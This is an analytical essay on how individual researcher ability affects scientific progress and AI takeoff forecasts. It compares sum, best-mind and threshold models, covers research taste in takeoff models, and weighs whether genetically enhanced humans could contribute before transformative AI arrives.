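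A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose $n$ people are able to make a discovery, and each has a chance $\lambda$ of making it in any year. The expected wait is about

$$\text{wait} = \frac{1}{n\lambda}$$

In the threshold model, $n$ counts only the people above the threshold. If $\lambda$ is 2% a year, one such person would take 50 years on average to find the answer, and ten would take 5. Removing one of the ten would add only about seven months, but if only one person were capable, removing them would mean that nobody ever found the answer. An enhanced person is therefore most valuable for problems that hardly anyone else can solve.

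Frequent near-ties suggest that $n$ is large for many discoveries. With 100 capable people, the second discovery would come about six months after the first even if the first stayed secret. With two, it would take another 50 years. Near-ties can also occur because a new instrument or an earlier result makes a discovery possible for everyone at once. The timing then depends more on that instrument or result than on anyone's ability, which also makes the individual discoverer less important.

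Lists of famous examples can't show how common independent discovery is. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes a more systematic attempt to measure it, Hagstrom's 1966 survey of 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Of those who responded, 63% said that someone else had published their result first at least once in their career, and 16% said more than once. Duplication is therefore a normal part of research, but it does not affect most papers. For example, a scientist who publishes 30 papers and is beaten to one result has been beaten on only about 3% of their projects.

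General relativity is the usual example of a discovery that depended on one person. Some people who favour enhancing intelligence guess that Einstein found the theory about three times as fast as other physicists would have. But the mathematician David Hilbert was working on the same equations in 1915 and presented his work five days before Einstein, though historians still dispute what it contained at that point. Dynomight's *Winner take all science* reports a consensus that Einstein made the larger contribution, but that both men had new insights and benefited from each other's work. Hilbert's part in the last stage does not show that he would have started without Einstein. The example supports the view that finishing the theory, at least, required very high ability, which at least two people had.

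### When leading scientists die or lose their jobs

The effects of a scientist's death provide more direct evidence of what that person contributed. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 academic stars who died early and unexpectedly. Their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. Stars therefore raise other people's output as well as producing their own, which the sum model misses if it treats each person's output as independent.

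The effect on a whole field is different. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. It compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had worked with about 31,000 similar subfields whose stars had survived. After a death, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 21%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers, so total output rose by around 5%, although this estimate is imprecise.

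Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They addressed its central questions but drew on ideas from other fields. The number of papers by non-collaborators in the top 1% for citations rose by 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not clearly change. Very few of the stars had controlled funding or journals. In their last five years, only three served on federal grant panels and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away mainly because they did not want to challenge someone so eminent.

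This is strong evidence against the best-mind model for the life sciences, because if progress had depended on the star, the subfield should have slowed. The counts leave out the stars' own papers, both before and after the death, so they don't show that the subfields were better off without their stars. A subfield could gain 5% from everyone else and still lose more than that from the star. The typical star died at 61, so the study can't show what a field loses when someone dies at 35. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the results to pure mathematics or particle physics, where research is organised very differently.

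In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger (2016) compared how German science was affected by the Nazis' dismissal of scientists and by the bombing of university buildings during the Second World War. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered. Dismissing star scientists did much more damage than dismissing others.

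The two results are compatible because one concerns departments and the other concerns fields. A department that loses a star may never hire an equal, but people from anywhere can move into a subfield. Dismissed scientists could also continue their research abroad, so the loss to German departments overstates the loss to science. Waldinger's findings are consistent with scientific output being the sum of individual contributions, with a few people contributing far more than the rest. The findings are a weaker guide to fields that now depend on expensive equipment such as particle accelerators, because buildings and instruments may matter more in those fields than they did in the 1930s.

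### More researchers without faster progress

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that output per researcher had fallen in every area they examined. For example, doubling the number of components on a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. These findings conflict with a model in which progress is a simple sum of researchers' work and problems stay equally hard, since ten times as many researchers would then make discoveries ten times as fast.

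The best-mind model can easily explain this. Increasing the number of researchers from 10,000 to 180,000 raises the expected ability of the best one by only about 0.65 standard deviations. On the curve used earlier, this would increase the best person's output by less than 40%. Problems would have to become only 1.4 times as hard to cancel that gain, compared with 18 times as hard under the sum model.

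That calculation shows how differently the models treat the number of researchers, but it isn't good evidence that chip design depends on one best mind. Chips have run into physical limits, and the work requires many kinds of specialist. Bloom and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that ideas are getting harder to find, which is compatible with a model that adds up researchers' contributions. More people working at once can also duplicate one another's work, as Hagstrom's survey suggests. Telling these explanations apart requires not only the number of researchers and the rate of progress but also an independent measure of difficulty.

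Major discoveries show a similar pattern. Popular Science's *‘Disruptive’ science is slowing* describes a study that found that "disruptive" results had not kept pace with the growth of science since 1945 in any field it covered. Measures of disruption usually check whether later papers that cite a discovery also cite earlier work. If they don't, the discovery seems to have replaced that work. Changes in citation habits could affect this measure, so the study supports Bloom and colleagues' finding only weakly. Their finding is also more relevant to enhancement, because it compares research effort with a physical outcome.

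The extra researchers may also be less able than earlier ones, which could explain both sets of results. The historian of science Derek Price expected the number of good scientists to grow more slowly than the total number of scientists. Cole and Meyer's results are evidence against this for physics in the 1960s, but the same may not hold for a much larger expansion. If Price was right, raising everyone's ability would be more useful than recruiting more people.

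### Teams and weak links

Jones's argument that each generation has more to learn also helps explain why research teams have grown. People who each know a smaller part of their field have to combine what they know. Some particle physics teams were already extremely large decades ago. Science Musings (1990) described a three-page paper from the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory with 225 authors.

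None of the three models fits a project in which every part has to work. If ten specialists each have a 90% chance of completing their part, the project succeeds only 35% of the time. Raising one specialist's chance to 99% increases this to 38%, while raising everyone's to 92% increases it to 43%. One brilliant member can't make up for failures elsewhere, so such projects benefit more from small gains for everyone than the sum model suggests.

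Teams can also make the best mind more important. A leader with excellent research taste can choose the question for hundreds of people, and a bad choice can waste all their work. If a leader's judgement makes a 200-person project 10% more productive, the gain is equivalent to adding 20 people. A long author list shows that the work needed many people, but not how many of them supplied the central ideas. Team growth is therefore good evidence that one person can no longer do the whole job, but it does little to show that exceptional people matter less.

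### Problems that numbers cannot solve

Some people who want to create far more intelligent humans argue that a few people well beyond today's best could solve problems that no number of ordinary researchers could. Understanding a very hard problem may require one person to hold all its parts in mind at once, and a committee cannot do this by dividing the parts among its members. Few physicists understood general relativity even after Einstein published it, so a huge research programme might not have found it much sooner.

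A more speculative version holds that people more than about 6 SDs above the mean could observe and improve their own thinking so well that their advantage would keep growing. Its supporters admit that they base this on impressions of a handful of famous people. Others who favour strong enhancement see no reason for a sudden change at that point, and expect new abilities to appear all along the scale, often in weaker forms first.

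Sceptics reply that about 100 billion people have lived, and none seems to have been ten or a hundred times as capable as John von Neumann. This is some evidence that differences at the very top are modest. But most of them had little education and no chance to do research. Even if all 100 billion had been well educated, the expected best would have been about 6.8 SDs above average, slightly below the 7 SDs that tsvibt hopes to reach, so we can't tell from history what such a person could do.

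A stronger objection is that even an extraordinary person has limited time and attention. They can follow only one difficult line of thought at a time, can't easily pass on their ways of thinking, and may choose to work on something else. Some supporters would therefore rather have many exceptional people than one. They compare this to the Manhattan Project, which brought together many very able scientists to build the atomic bomb.

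The choice of model makes a very large difference. On the more generous curve from the previous section, a gain of 7 SDs multiplies a person's output by 33, so 1,000 such people would add the equivalent of 33,000 ordinary scientists, or 0.3% of Bostrom's 10 million. His 1% drug would add three times as much. Creating 1,000 such people would therefore transform science only if important problems require ability near or above the present limit, or if output rises far more steeply with ability at the top than it does among existing researchers.

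Whether such thresholds exist is still uncertain. The Mathematical Olympiad and Finnish inventor data are evidence against a high threshold for ordinary research and invention, but they can't rule one out for a few exceptionally hard problems, because a problem that nobody can solve leaves no successful researchers to study.

### Which problems fit which model

The sum model fits work that people can divide into parts, each useful by itself. Examples include testing thousands of chemical compounds, cataloguing species and collecting data for a medical trial. A brilliant person might design a better trial but would still need enough patients and staff to run it.

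The best-mind model fits problems where one answer serves everyone and is much easier to check than to find. Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. Theoretical physics may be another, since it needs little equipment. Nintil quotes the physicist Lee Smolin, who thinks that perhaps two dozen theorists are pursuing their own ambitious approaches to the deepest problems in physics. Even a correct answer may be of little use for years if other experts can't check it.

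The threshold model fits best when a problem requires mastering something difficult before any progress is possible, but then offers plenty of work for everyone who has mastered it. The threshold may not be intelligence. Nintil also quotes Donald Braben, who estimates that the twentieth century had about 300 researchers who transformed their fields. He believes that almost any serious researcher could do the same at some point, given enough courage, determination and luck. If he is right, giving researchers more freedom might produce more great discoveries than making them more intelligent.

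Large fields usually contain several kinds of problem. CRISPR gene editing began when researchers noticed strange repeated sequences in bacteria. They then worked out what the sequences were for, turned them into a tool and improved it. Noticing the sequences required data that many people had collected, while turning them into a tool depended more on a few good ideas. A greater supply of ability would have helped with the first step, and better minds might have made the later ones happen sooner.

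Research on human enhancement is also mixed in how much it depends on the best minds. Finding the genetic variants that affect intelligence requires large data sets, which no individual, however able, can replace. Working out how to reset the chemical marks in laboratory-made eggs might depend more on a few insights.

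## What researcher ability does in models of AI takeoff

An AI company needs labour (the people and AI agents who write code and run experiments) and experiment compute (the chips on which it tests ideas) to improve its software. Because most ideas fail, it also needs research taste to choose which ones to test. Forecasters combine these inputs differently in their models of takeoff, and their choices largely determine whether one better researcher is worth more than many ordinary ones in a given model.

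### More workers and the same chips

Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run ten large experiments at a time. If the chips often sit idle while programmers write code, hiring more programmers will speed up the work. Once the chips are always busy, new programmers mostly add experiments to a queue. They can still reduce the computing time each experiment needs or check the results more carefully, but each new programmer helps less than the last.

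Cotra's model, described earlier, gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so ten times the labour makes algorithms improve about three times as fast. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa, gives labour a much smaller weight:

$$\text{software progress} \propto L^{a} \times C^{c}$$

$L$ is labour and $C$ is compute. Kwa's ranges, which he calls educated guesses, put $a$ between about 0.1 and 0.35. At the midpoint of 0.21, ten times the labour produces only 1.6 times the progress.

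The AI Futures Project's model has a stricter limit. Kwa summarised its equations in the online discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The rate at which a company gets through experiments is

$$X = \left(w\,\tilde{C}^{\rho} + (1-w)\,\tilde{L}^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

$\tilde{C}$ and $\tilde{L}$ are compute and coding labour after an allowance for diminishing returns. For labour, the allowance is a square root, so 100 times as many coders count as ten times as much coding. The weight $w$ sets the importance of compute, and $\rho$ sets how easily one input can replace the other. If $\rho$ were 0, the formula would reduce to the kind of multiplication that Cotra and Kwa use. If it were very negative, the scarcer input alone would set the pace. The forecasters' median is −0.155, which is close to multiplication, but any negative value limits how much even unlimited coders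 could speed up research. Their 90% interval for the maximum speedup runs from 2 to 201 times.

The table shows how much progress speeds up when labour grows but compute does not. The last column assumes a maximum speedup of 20, the midpoint of the interval on a logarithmic scale.

| Labour | Cotra's model | Kwa's model | AI Futures model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.6 times | 1.5 times |
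| 100 times | 10 times | 2.6 times | 2.1 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 4.3 times | 2.9 times |

Nobody has good measurements of these weights, and the difference between the columns is large. The AI Futures model also fixes the shares of a company's compute that go to training, experiments and automated coding. Lifland expects a company with vast amounts of labour to adapt by turning to research that needs less compute, which would make takeoff somewhat faster than the model predicts.

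### What taste adds

Research taste lets a company learn more from the same chips. In the simple version in *Pseudocode for the model*, an undated draft for a takeoff model, a team with a taste of 4 draws four possible experiments at random and runs the most promising one. This works like embryo selection, with the same diminishing returns as the number of candidates grows.

Taste can help only if people can partly predict which experiments will work. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, compares innovation to a search for high ground. Intelligence could help the searcher a great deal if the landscape has some hidden structure, but only the number of tests matters if the heights are random.

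Some evidence suggests that AI research has structure. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) asked AI models to predict the scores of 1,173 machine learning experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The models' accuracy was about halfway between that of a crude method, which guesses that each score will equal the previous one, and the limit set by random variation. The experiments were small, but their results were predictable enough for good judgement to save compute.

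### The three stages of the AI Futures model

The model's three stages end at the milestones described earlier: the Automated Coder, the Superhuman AI Researcher and superintelligence.

Coding matters less as the stages go on, because chips become the main limit. Taste then does most of the work:

$$\text{growth rate of software efficiency} \propto \frac{T \times X}{S^{\beta}}$$

$T$ is the company's research taste, $X$ is the experiment rate from the earlier formula, and $S$ is software efficiency, or how much ability the company gets from a given amount of compute. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

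Takeoff is fastest if better taste improves the software enough to produce still better taste, each time more quickly than before. The forecasters call this a taste-only singularity, because it needs no extra chips or coders. It happens only if each gain in software efficiency improves the AI's taste by more than it raises the research effort needed for the next gain. With Lifland's median values, doubling software efficiency raises the effort needed for the next doubling by 24% but improves the AI's taste by only 19%, so each doubling of taste takes about 20% longer than the one before.

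This is close enough to the boundary that small changes reverse the result. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings speed up. Many of the others still reach superintelligence quickly because compute keeps growing. In the middle simulation, going from Automated Coder to superintelligence takes five years. Both main forecasters expect it to be faster, with medians of about two years for Lifland and 1.5 for Kokotajlo. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an estimate from the project of 1.5 years at full speed for a shorter step, from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything.

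Kokotajlo calls it the best existing model of its kind but trusts it less on takeoff speed than on dates. He also wants to study whether steps that must happen in sequence could become a limit, since the model assumes experiment compute will be the main one.

### How much better the best researcher is

According to Kwa's summary, human research taste in the model is lognormally distributed. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and one at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 SDs higher, has a taste of 3.70. Members of the AI Futures team corrected other details in their reply but not that figure. The same forecasters' earlier *Takeoff Forecast*, part of AI 2027, also based its milestones on the gap between median and best researchers, and AI 2027 put the gap in taste within a company at about threefold.

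A ratio of 3.7 implies that each SD multiplies taste by about 1.5, or a $\sigma$ of 0.42. Sinatra and colleagues' stable personal factor for physicists had a $\sigma$ of 0.46. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, since the physicists' figure describes citations, while the figure for taste is a judgement about choosing experiments.

The ratio affects takeoff because the forecasters assume that each doubling of effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) moves AI up the human scale by a certain number of SDs. Taste therefore improves faster when each SD is worth more. The next table changes only the ratio and keeps Lifland's other median values.

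| Best researcher compared with the median | Time for each doubling of taste, compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 43% longer |
| 3.7 times | About 20% longer |
| 5.3 times | The same |
| 10 times | 18% shorter |

A takeoff therefore needs more chips to keep going if the ratio is 3, but can accelerate without them if it is 10. Nobody has measured the ratio well enough to rule out either value.

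### Averaging the laboratory

In the model, a company's research taste is the average of its researchers' taste. AI replaces everyone whose taste is worse than its own, so the first gains are small. If each replaced researcher is counted as having the AI's taste, an AI with median taste raises the average by only 12%. An AI at the 90th percentile raises it by 61%, and one at the 99.9th percentile raises it to 3.4 times its original level.

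Under averaging, one exceptional researcher makes little difference. On the same curve, a person 7 SDs above the median would have a taste of about 19, but adding that person to a laboratory of 1,000 would raise its average by less than 2%. Kwa doubts this is realistic, because the best researchers can set the direction for everyone else. A member of the AI Futures team agreed that another method might be better and said they had planned to change it but ran out of time. The team also leaves out the possibility that people and AI have complementary kinds of taste.

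Another commenter objected to treating taste as a general ability, arguing that researchers acquire it by watching experiments succeed and fail, and that it goes out of date as the field moves on. If so, copies of today's best researcher would lose part of their advantage unless they kept learning from new experiments. Experiment compute would then be even more important, because researchers would need it to keep their taste current as well as to get results.

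### Nine standard deviations above the median

The third stage includes a Superintelligent AI Researcher, whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median. If the best human is 3.1 SDs above the median, this AI is 9.3 SDs above it. On a bell curve, only about one person in $10^{19}$ would be at least 9 SDs above the median, so the AI Futures Project defines such levels by imagining an unlimited number of parallel Earths.

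Kwa worked out what the curve implies at 9 SDs:

$$3.7^{9/3} \approx 50$$

He wrote that he had no idea whether such a researcher would find ideas 50 times better. The calculation rounds 3.1 SDs down to 3, and without the rounding the answer is about 45 at 9 SDs and 51 at 9.3. The rounding matters much less than the assumption that each SD keeps multiplying taste by the same amount, even at three times the distance from the median of any researcher in the data.

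The team replied that the model includes upper limits on taste, so growth eventually falls below this curve, but that the curve is a good approximation around the human range. They also cited a survey of 12 people, using the answers to compare the gain in taste per SD between the 90th percentile and the top with the gain per SD between the median and the top. If the gain per SD were constant, the ratio would be 1. The ratio was 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000, and 0.95 if the best of 100.

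That result is weaker than it looks, because the two ranges overlap by more than half, which pulls the ratio towards 1 whatever the shape of the curve. Twelve opinions about human researchers also can't show what happens at 9 SDs. A member of the team said to take the opinions "with a huge grain of salt".

### A test of taste in AI systems

Jaffe and Sherburn have since measured a part of research taste directly. They gave 20 AI models eight machine learning problems and allowed 40 hours on one H100, a common AI chip, for each attempt. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same for everyone, wrote the code. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt set the standard.

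The experts needed 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach a comparable score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The best such multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. When Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into the AI Futures model, the chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median arrival of superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the result a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. Their starting figure of 51% is higher than the 38% published in December 2025.

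There are good reasons not to accept it at face value. The quality of the models' final results doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. AI seems to be getting much faster at reaching good answers but improving more slowly at finding excellent ones. Hiding the scoring rule roughly halved the multiplier, but with only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. The test also leaves out choosing which problem to work on, which may be the most valuable part of a leading researcher's taste.

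None of the 540 classified AI submissions contained a truly new component. The human submissions didn't either, so the result is as much evidence about 40-hour problems as about AI. In the reviewed attempts, the best human experts had an important advantage in telling real improvements from chance. They measured how much results varied and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

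### Pay and ability

Judging by salaries, the spread of ability seems far wider than 3.7. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that the best-paid researchers earn over ten times as much as most colleagues at leading AI companies, and perhaps over 100 times as much as an average postdoctoral researcher. If ability differed by the same factor, copying a top researcher could speed up AI development enormously.

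Small differences in ability can produce large differences in pay, which the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. Usain Bolt, for example, won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, and most people can't name the runner-up. The effect appears when one person's work can reach a huge market and several slightly weaker people can't replace that person. AI research meets both conditions, because one improvement can reach nearly a billion ChatGPT users and limited compute prevents a company from replacing good judgement with more attempts.

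Epoch AI gives the example of a company that can run ten large experiments at once. A superstar gets insights from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring several very good researchers doesn't help much, because they find the same two insights. The superstar is only 1.5 times as productive but may be worth a very large salary, especially to a company that believes it is in a race. Pay also rewards management skill and knowledge of a rival's secret results.

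This is a convincing reason not to infer ability from salaries, though it leaves the true ratio unknown. Epoch AI doubts that much of the case for an intelligence explosion depends on pay gaps. The AI Futures model supports that doubt, since even Lifland's fast scenarios don't require a hundredfold ratio.

### Slow corporations

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and Eli Lifland proposed a thought experiment that doesn't require estimating any of these numbers. It compares companies that have the same total compute but differ in the number, speed and quality of their staff. A company with slower staff is like one that has a year's worth of computing power but only a week to use it. If this company also had fewer and less able researchers, most people would expect it to achieve much less than a normal one.

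An automated company would be the reverse of the slow corporation, with far more researchers than today's companies have, all of them faster and as good as the best people. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that anyone who expects the slow corporation to fall far behind today's companies should expect the automated one to pull far ahead, because otherwise today's companies would have to be at exactly the point where better staff stop helping.

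The inference depends on how labour and compute combine. In Kwa's model it holds exactly, because a tenfold cut in labour divides progress by 1.6 and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 1.6. With a strict bottleneck it fails, because losing workers would slow progress by leaving chips idle, while adding workers would not speed it up. Today's companies may well be near such a bottleneck, because they choose how many people to hire partly according to how many chips they have. The AI Futures model falls between these cases. On the assumptions used above, a thousandfold cut in labour divides progress by 4.5, while a thousandfold increase multiplies it by only 2.9.

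Some of the slow corporation's loss also comes from lack of time for experiments rather than lack of thought, because a training run that takes a month cannot finish within the week-long deadline, however many chips the company has. Faster staff at the automated company wouldn't shorten its training runs.

A third difficulty is that the number, speed and quality of researchers all change together, so someone could agree that the automated company would make much faster progress and still not know whether numbers or talent made the difference. The thought experiment is most useful against the view that chips are the only limit, because that view implies that the slow corporation would do nearly as well as a normal one.

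### Running out of reachable ideas

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, while AI agents pick faster but can reach only the lower part. The fraction of apples left is

$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

The agents can reach a share $\lambda$ of the apples. $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on human and agent work, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are the rates at which humans and agents find apples.

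Suppose there are 100 apples and agents can reach 60. If each unit of agent work finds half the remaining apples within reach, the first unit finds 30, the second 15 and the third 7.5. If each unit of human work finds a fifth of all the remaining apples, people working alone find only 20 with the first unit, but after four units they have found more in total than the agents, and they can continue past 60. Agent work therefore can't be converted into human work at a fixed rate, even when one agent is better than one person at first.

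In this model, researchers of equal quality search independently and exhaust the same set of ideas, finding less as fewer ideas remain. Real researchers can divide up the search, and two people with different backgrounds may not reach exactly the same ideas. Cunningham and Shetty note that directed search might change the results, and that their model omits the compute that experiments need.

The pattern fits what agents were doing in early 2026. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a small language model over two days. About 20 worked, and together they cut training time by around 11%, although most adjusted existing settings. In the NanoGPT speedrun, two improvements credited to AI each cut training time by about 1%, whereas Muon, a new training method that people devised, cut it by 21%.

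Each new generation of agents can find harder improvements than the last, so it brings a burst of progress that then fades. The bursts become self-sustaining only if every doubling of the agents' time horizon helps them find enough improvements to more than double it again. That depends on how many remaining improvements are fairly easy for agents at each level of ability, which nobody knows.

### Copies of the average and copies of the best

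Once an AI can do a researcher's job, a company can run as many copies as its chips allow, so it matters a great deal whether that AI is as good as an average researcher or the best one.

In the AI Futures model, replacing every researcher with a copy of the best one multiplies research effort by 3.4. With compute fixed, a company would need roughly 3,000 times as much coding labour to get the same increase from average researchers. This figure depends on how much unlimited labour could speed up research. If the maximum speedup were 201-fold, the company would need about 120 times as much labour, and if it were twofold, no amount would be enough.

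| Model | Many copies of an average researcher | Copies of the best researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa's model | 2.6 times the progress from 100 times the labour | No separate benefit from taste |
| AI Futures model | About twice the progress from 100 times the labour | 3.4 times the progress with no extra labour |
| Epoch AI's example | Still two insights from ten experiments | Three insights, however many copies |
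| Slow corporations | Faster, unless chips are a strict limit | Faster still, by an unknown amount |
| Apple-picking model | A rapid burst that stops at the average researcher's reach | A burst that reaches higher before it stops |

(Cunningham and Shetty let all people reach the whole tree, so the last row extends their idea by giving the best researcher a longer reach.)

Neither kind of copy guarantees a fast takeoff. Because ideas get harder to find, a single 3.4-fold increase in effort speeds up growth only temporarily. At Lifland's median value of $\beta$, if nothing else changed, growth would return to its original rate once software had become about 50 times as efficient. Software would reach that efficiency in less than a third of the time it would have taken without the increase, so copies of the best researcher could still fit several years of progress into one or two.

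For progress to keep accelerating on the same chips, AI must keep improving beyond the best human researcher, fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of the work. Copies of an average researcher could also start that process if they found improvements that gave the next generation better research taste. They would be slower to start it, and in the apple-picking model they might run out of reachable ideas before finding those improvements.

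## Whether enhanced people could arrive in time to matter

Enhanced people can influence an AI takeoff only if they start work before it ends. In a 2025 comparison of the biological and AI routes to superintelligence, Beren Millidge expects strong genetic enhancement to take 15 to 30 years to come into wide use, and the children to need at least 20 more years to grow up. They would therefore begin contributing to research between about 2060 and 2075, and would then need more time to solve any particular problem.

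Millidge envisages a very large programme that would need laboratory-made eggs and sperm, artificial wombs, cheap, reliable DNA tests for embryos, much larger genetic studies, and the ability to edit many variants at once. He guesses that each child would cost about \$100,000, so a trillion dollars a year would pay for 10 million children, roughly the number born in China each year. Spending that much would answer Shulman's point that enhanced births would be few compared with the existing workforce.

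A smaller project could start sooner because it wouldn't need artificial wombs. As far as Millidge knows, nobody has yet kept even an animal embryo alive in one from fertilization to birth. But 20 years is not much time to allow for childhood and training, since very able people typically publish their first paper at about 25. These adjustments work in opposite directions, so 35 to 50 years is a reasonable range.

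### The chance that AI comes later

A simple way to compare these dates with AI is to assume a constant chance $h$ that transformative AI arrives in any given year. Transformative AI here means AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The probability that it has not arrived after $t$ years is

$$(1-h)^t$$

| Chance per year | Median wait | Not arrived after 35 years | Not arrived after 50 years |
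|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 49% | 36% |
| 3% | 23 years | 34% | 22% |
| 5% | 14 years | 17% | 8% |
| 10% | 7 years | 2.5% | 0.5% |

If transformative AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the fastest version of Millidge's programme has about a one in six chance of producing working researchers first. At 10% a year, the chance is one in 40. Metaculus users' median forecast of 2032 is close to the bottom row, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, with a median of 2050, are close to the 3% row. On most forecasts, enhanced people are likely to arrive too late, but how likely depends heavily on which forecast is right.

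### What a constant chance leaves out

The yearly chance of transformative AI probably won't stay the same. It could rise as AI takes over more of its own development, which would make the figures in the table too high. It could also drop sharply if growth in spending on chips slows before today's methods produce transformative AI. In *toby ord on where agi timelines go wrong*, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, says it is a mistake to assume that inputs will keep scaling at the same rate. If the yearly chance is 10% for ten years and 2% after that, the probability of no transformative AI after 35 years is 21%, about eight times the figure for a constant 10%.

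Ord's list also includes using a single estimate and ignoring its error bars. If the yearly chance of transformative AI is equally likely to be 2% or 10%, the probability of none after 35 years is the average of 49% and 2.5%, or 26%. Using the average yearly chance, 6%, would give only 11%. Uncertainty about the yearly chance makes a long wait more likely than the average implies, because nearly all of the probability of a long wait comes from the possibility that the yearly chance is low.

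The calculation also treats the timing of AI and enhancement as independent, although a war or a deep recession could delay both, and better AI could speed up biological research. It doesn't distinguish the arrival of AI from the end of takeoff either. If takeoff lasted decades, enhanced people who arrived after it began could still affect the outcome.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* describes a scenario in which companies fully automate AI research only by the end of 2045, and predicts a slower takeoff in that case than in one that begins earlier. But 2045 is still 15 years before Millidge's earliest date, so the takeoff would have to be very slow for enhanced people to take part in it.

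### Benson-Tilsen's case for starting anyway

In *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen accepts much of this. He writes that genetic enhancement would be almost useless if artificial general intelligence (AGI) came within 15 years. By AGI he means a system with general reasoning ability that could improve itself and would probably take over the world soon after its creation. He disagrees with people who are very confident that it will come that soon, such as those who put the chance above 80%. A constant 10% chance each year gives about an 80% chance within 15 years, while 5% a year gives about 54%.

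He doubts short timelines because he thinks today's systems got most of their abilities by copying the products of human thought. They do well where people have produced plenty of training data, but they need far more examples than a person does and are poor at forming new concepts. If so, rapid progress on tests is weak evidence of how close anyone is to a machine that can think well about unfamiliar problems. He also expects AI tools to help little with the most important research, because programming isn't the main obstacle there.

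The evidence is mixed. OpenAI's researchers still credit people with nearly all the central ideas behind their newest models, as Benson-Tilsen would expect. However, GPT-6 Astra has solved nearly all the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, and it is hard to explain all of that as copying. A commenter on the essay adds that training by trial and error can produce skills that appear nowhere in human text. The commenter thinks AI models may be able to design their own training tasks and build their successors by about 2031, but that the process could stay slow for many years. In that case, AGI would arrive early but the takeoff would still be long.

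Benson-Tilsen also argues that a credible plan for enhancement could weaken the motive for building AGI. AGI developers promise cures and abundance, which millions of very able people might provide with less danger. He doubts the effect is large. A company with billions of dollars in revenue is unlikely to stop because of a plan that would produce its first researchers in 2060.

### Reaching the goal ten years sooner

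His main argument doesn't require anyone to expect a long wait. Suppose enhanced people would eventually remove the danger from AGI, and that extra funding now would let them do it in year 40 instead of year 50. The funding makes a difference only if AGI would have arrived between those two dates, and the probability of that is

$$(1-h)^{40} - (1-h)^{50}$$

At 5% a year, this is 12.9% − 7.7%, or about 5 percentage points. At 10%, it is 1.5% − 0.5%, or about 1 point. Benson-Tilsen considers even a one-point reduction in the risk of human extinction very valuable.

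*The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) works through a more detailed model. In the model, the enhanced children take 20 years to grow up once the method exists. They then complete ten successive stages of research, each lasting two years on average, so they finish about 40 years after the method is ready. Having the method in 10 years instead of 15 lowers the risk by 3.1 percentage points if the chance of AGI is 3% a year, by 1.8 points if it is 5%, and by only about 0.3 points if it is 10%.

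These results assume that AGI would certainly be disastrous without the plan and that enhanced people would certainly succeed if they had enough time. Benson-Tilsen says readers should scale the numbers down for both. If AGI had a one in five chance of causing a disaster, and enhanced people a one in three chance of preventing it, the 5-point benefit would shrink to about 0.3 points. He also admits that it may be impossible to bring the plan forward by 5 or 10 years. The model treats the date of AGI as fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that enhanced people would bring it closer.

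Others object that the same effort could do more elsewhere. One commenter on *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen's appeal to the effective altruism movement, called it very indirect to create smarter people in the hope that they would solve the problem, and thought it more practical to work on AI safety itself. Benson-Tilsen answers that very few people work on enhancement, so someone who joins the field might be the third person trying to speed it up, compared with perhaps the 3,000th working on AI safety.

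The point about the value of one more person is fair, but it holds only if the work can be sped up. It also matters less to someone who puts the yearly chance of AGI at 10% or more, because most of the danger then comes in the next decade, when only faster methods can help. The calculation is a good argument for modest investment by people who are unsure about timelines, but it only weakly supports making enhancement the main response to AI.

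### Enhancement during a pause

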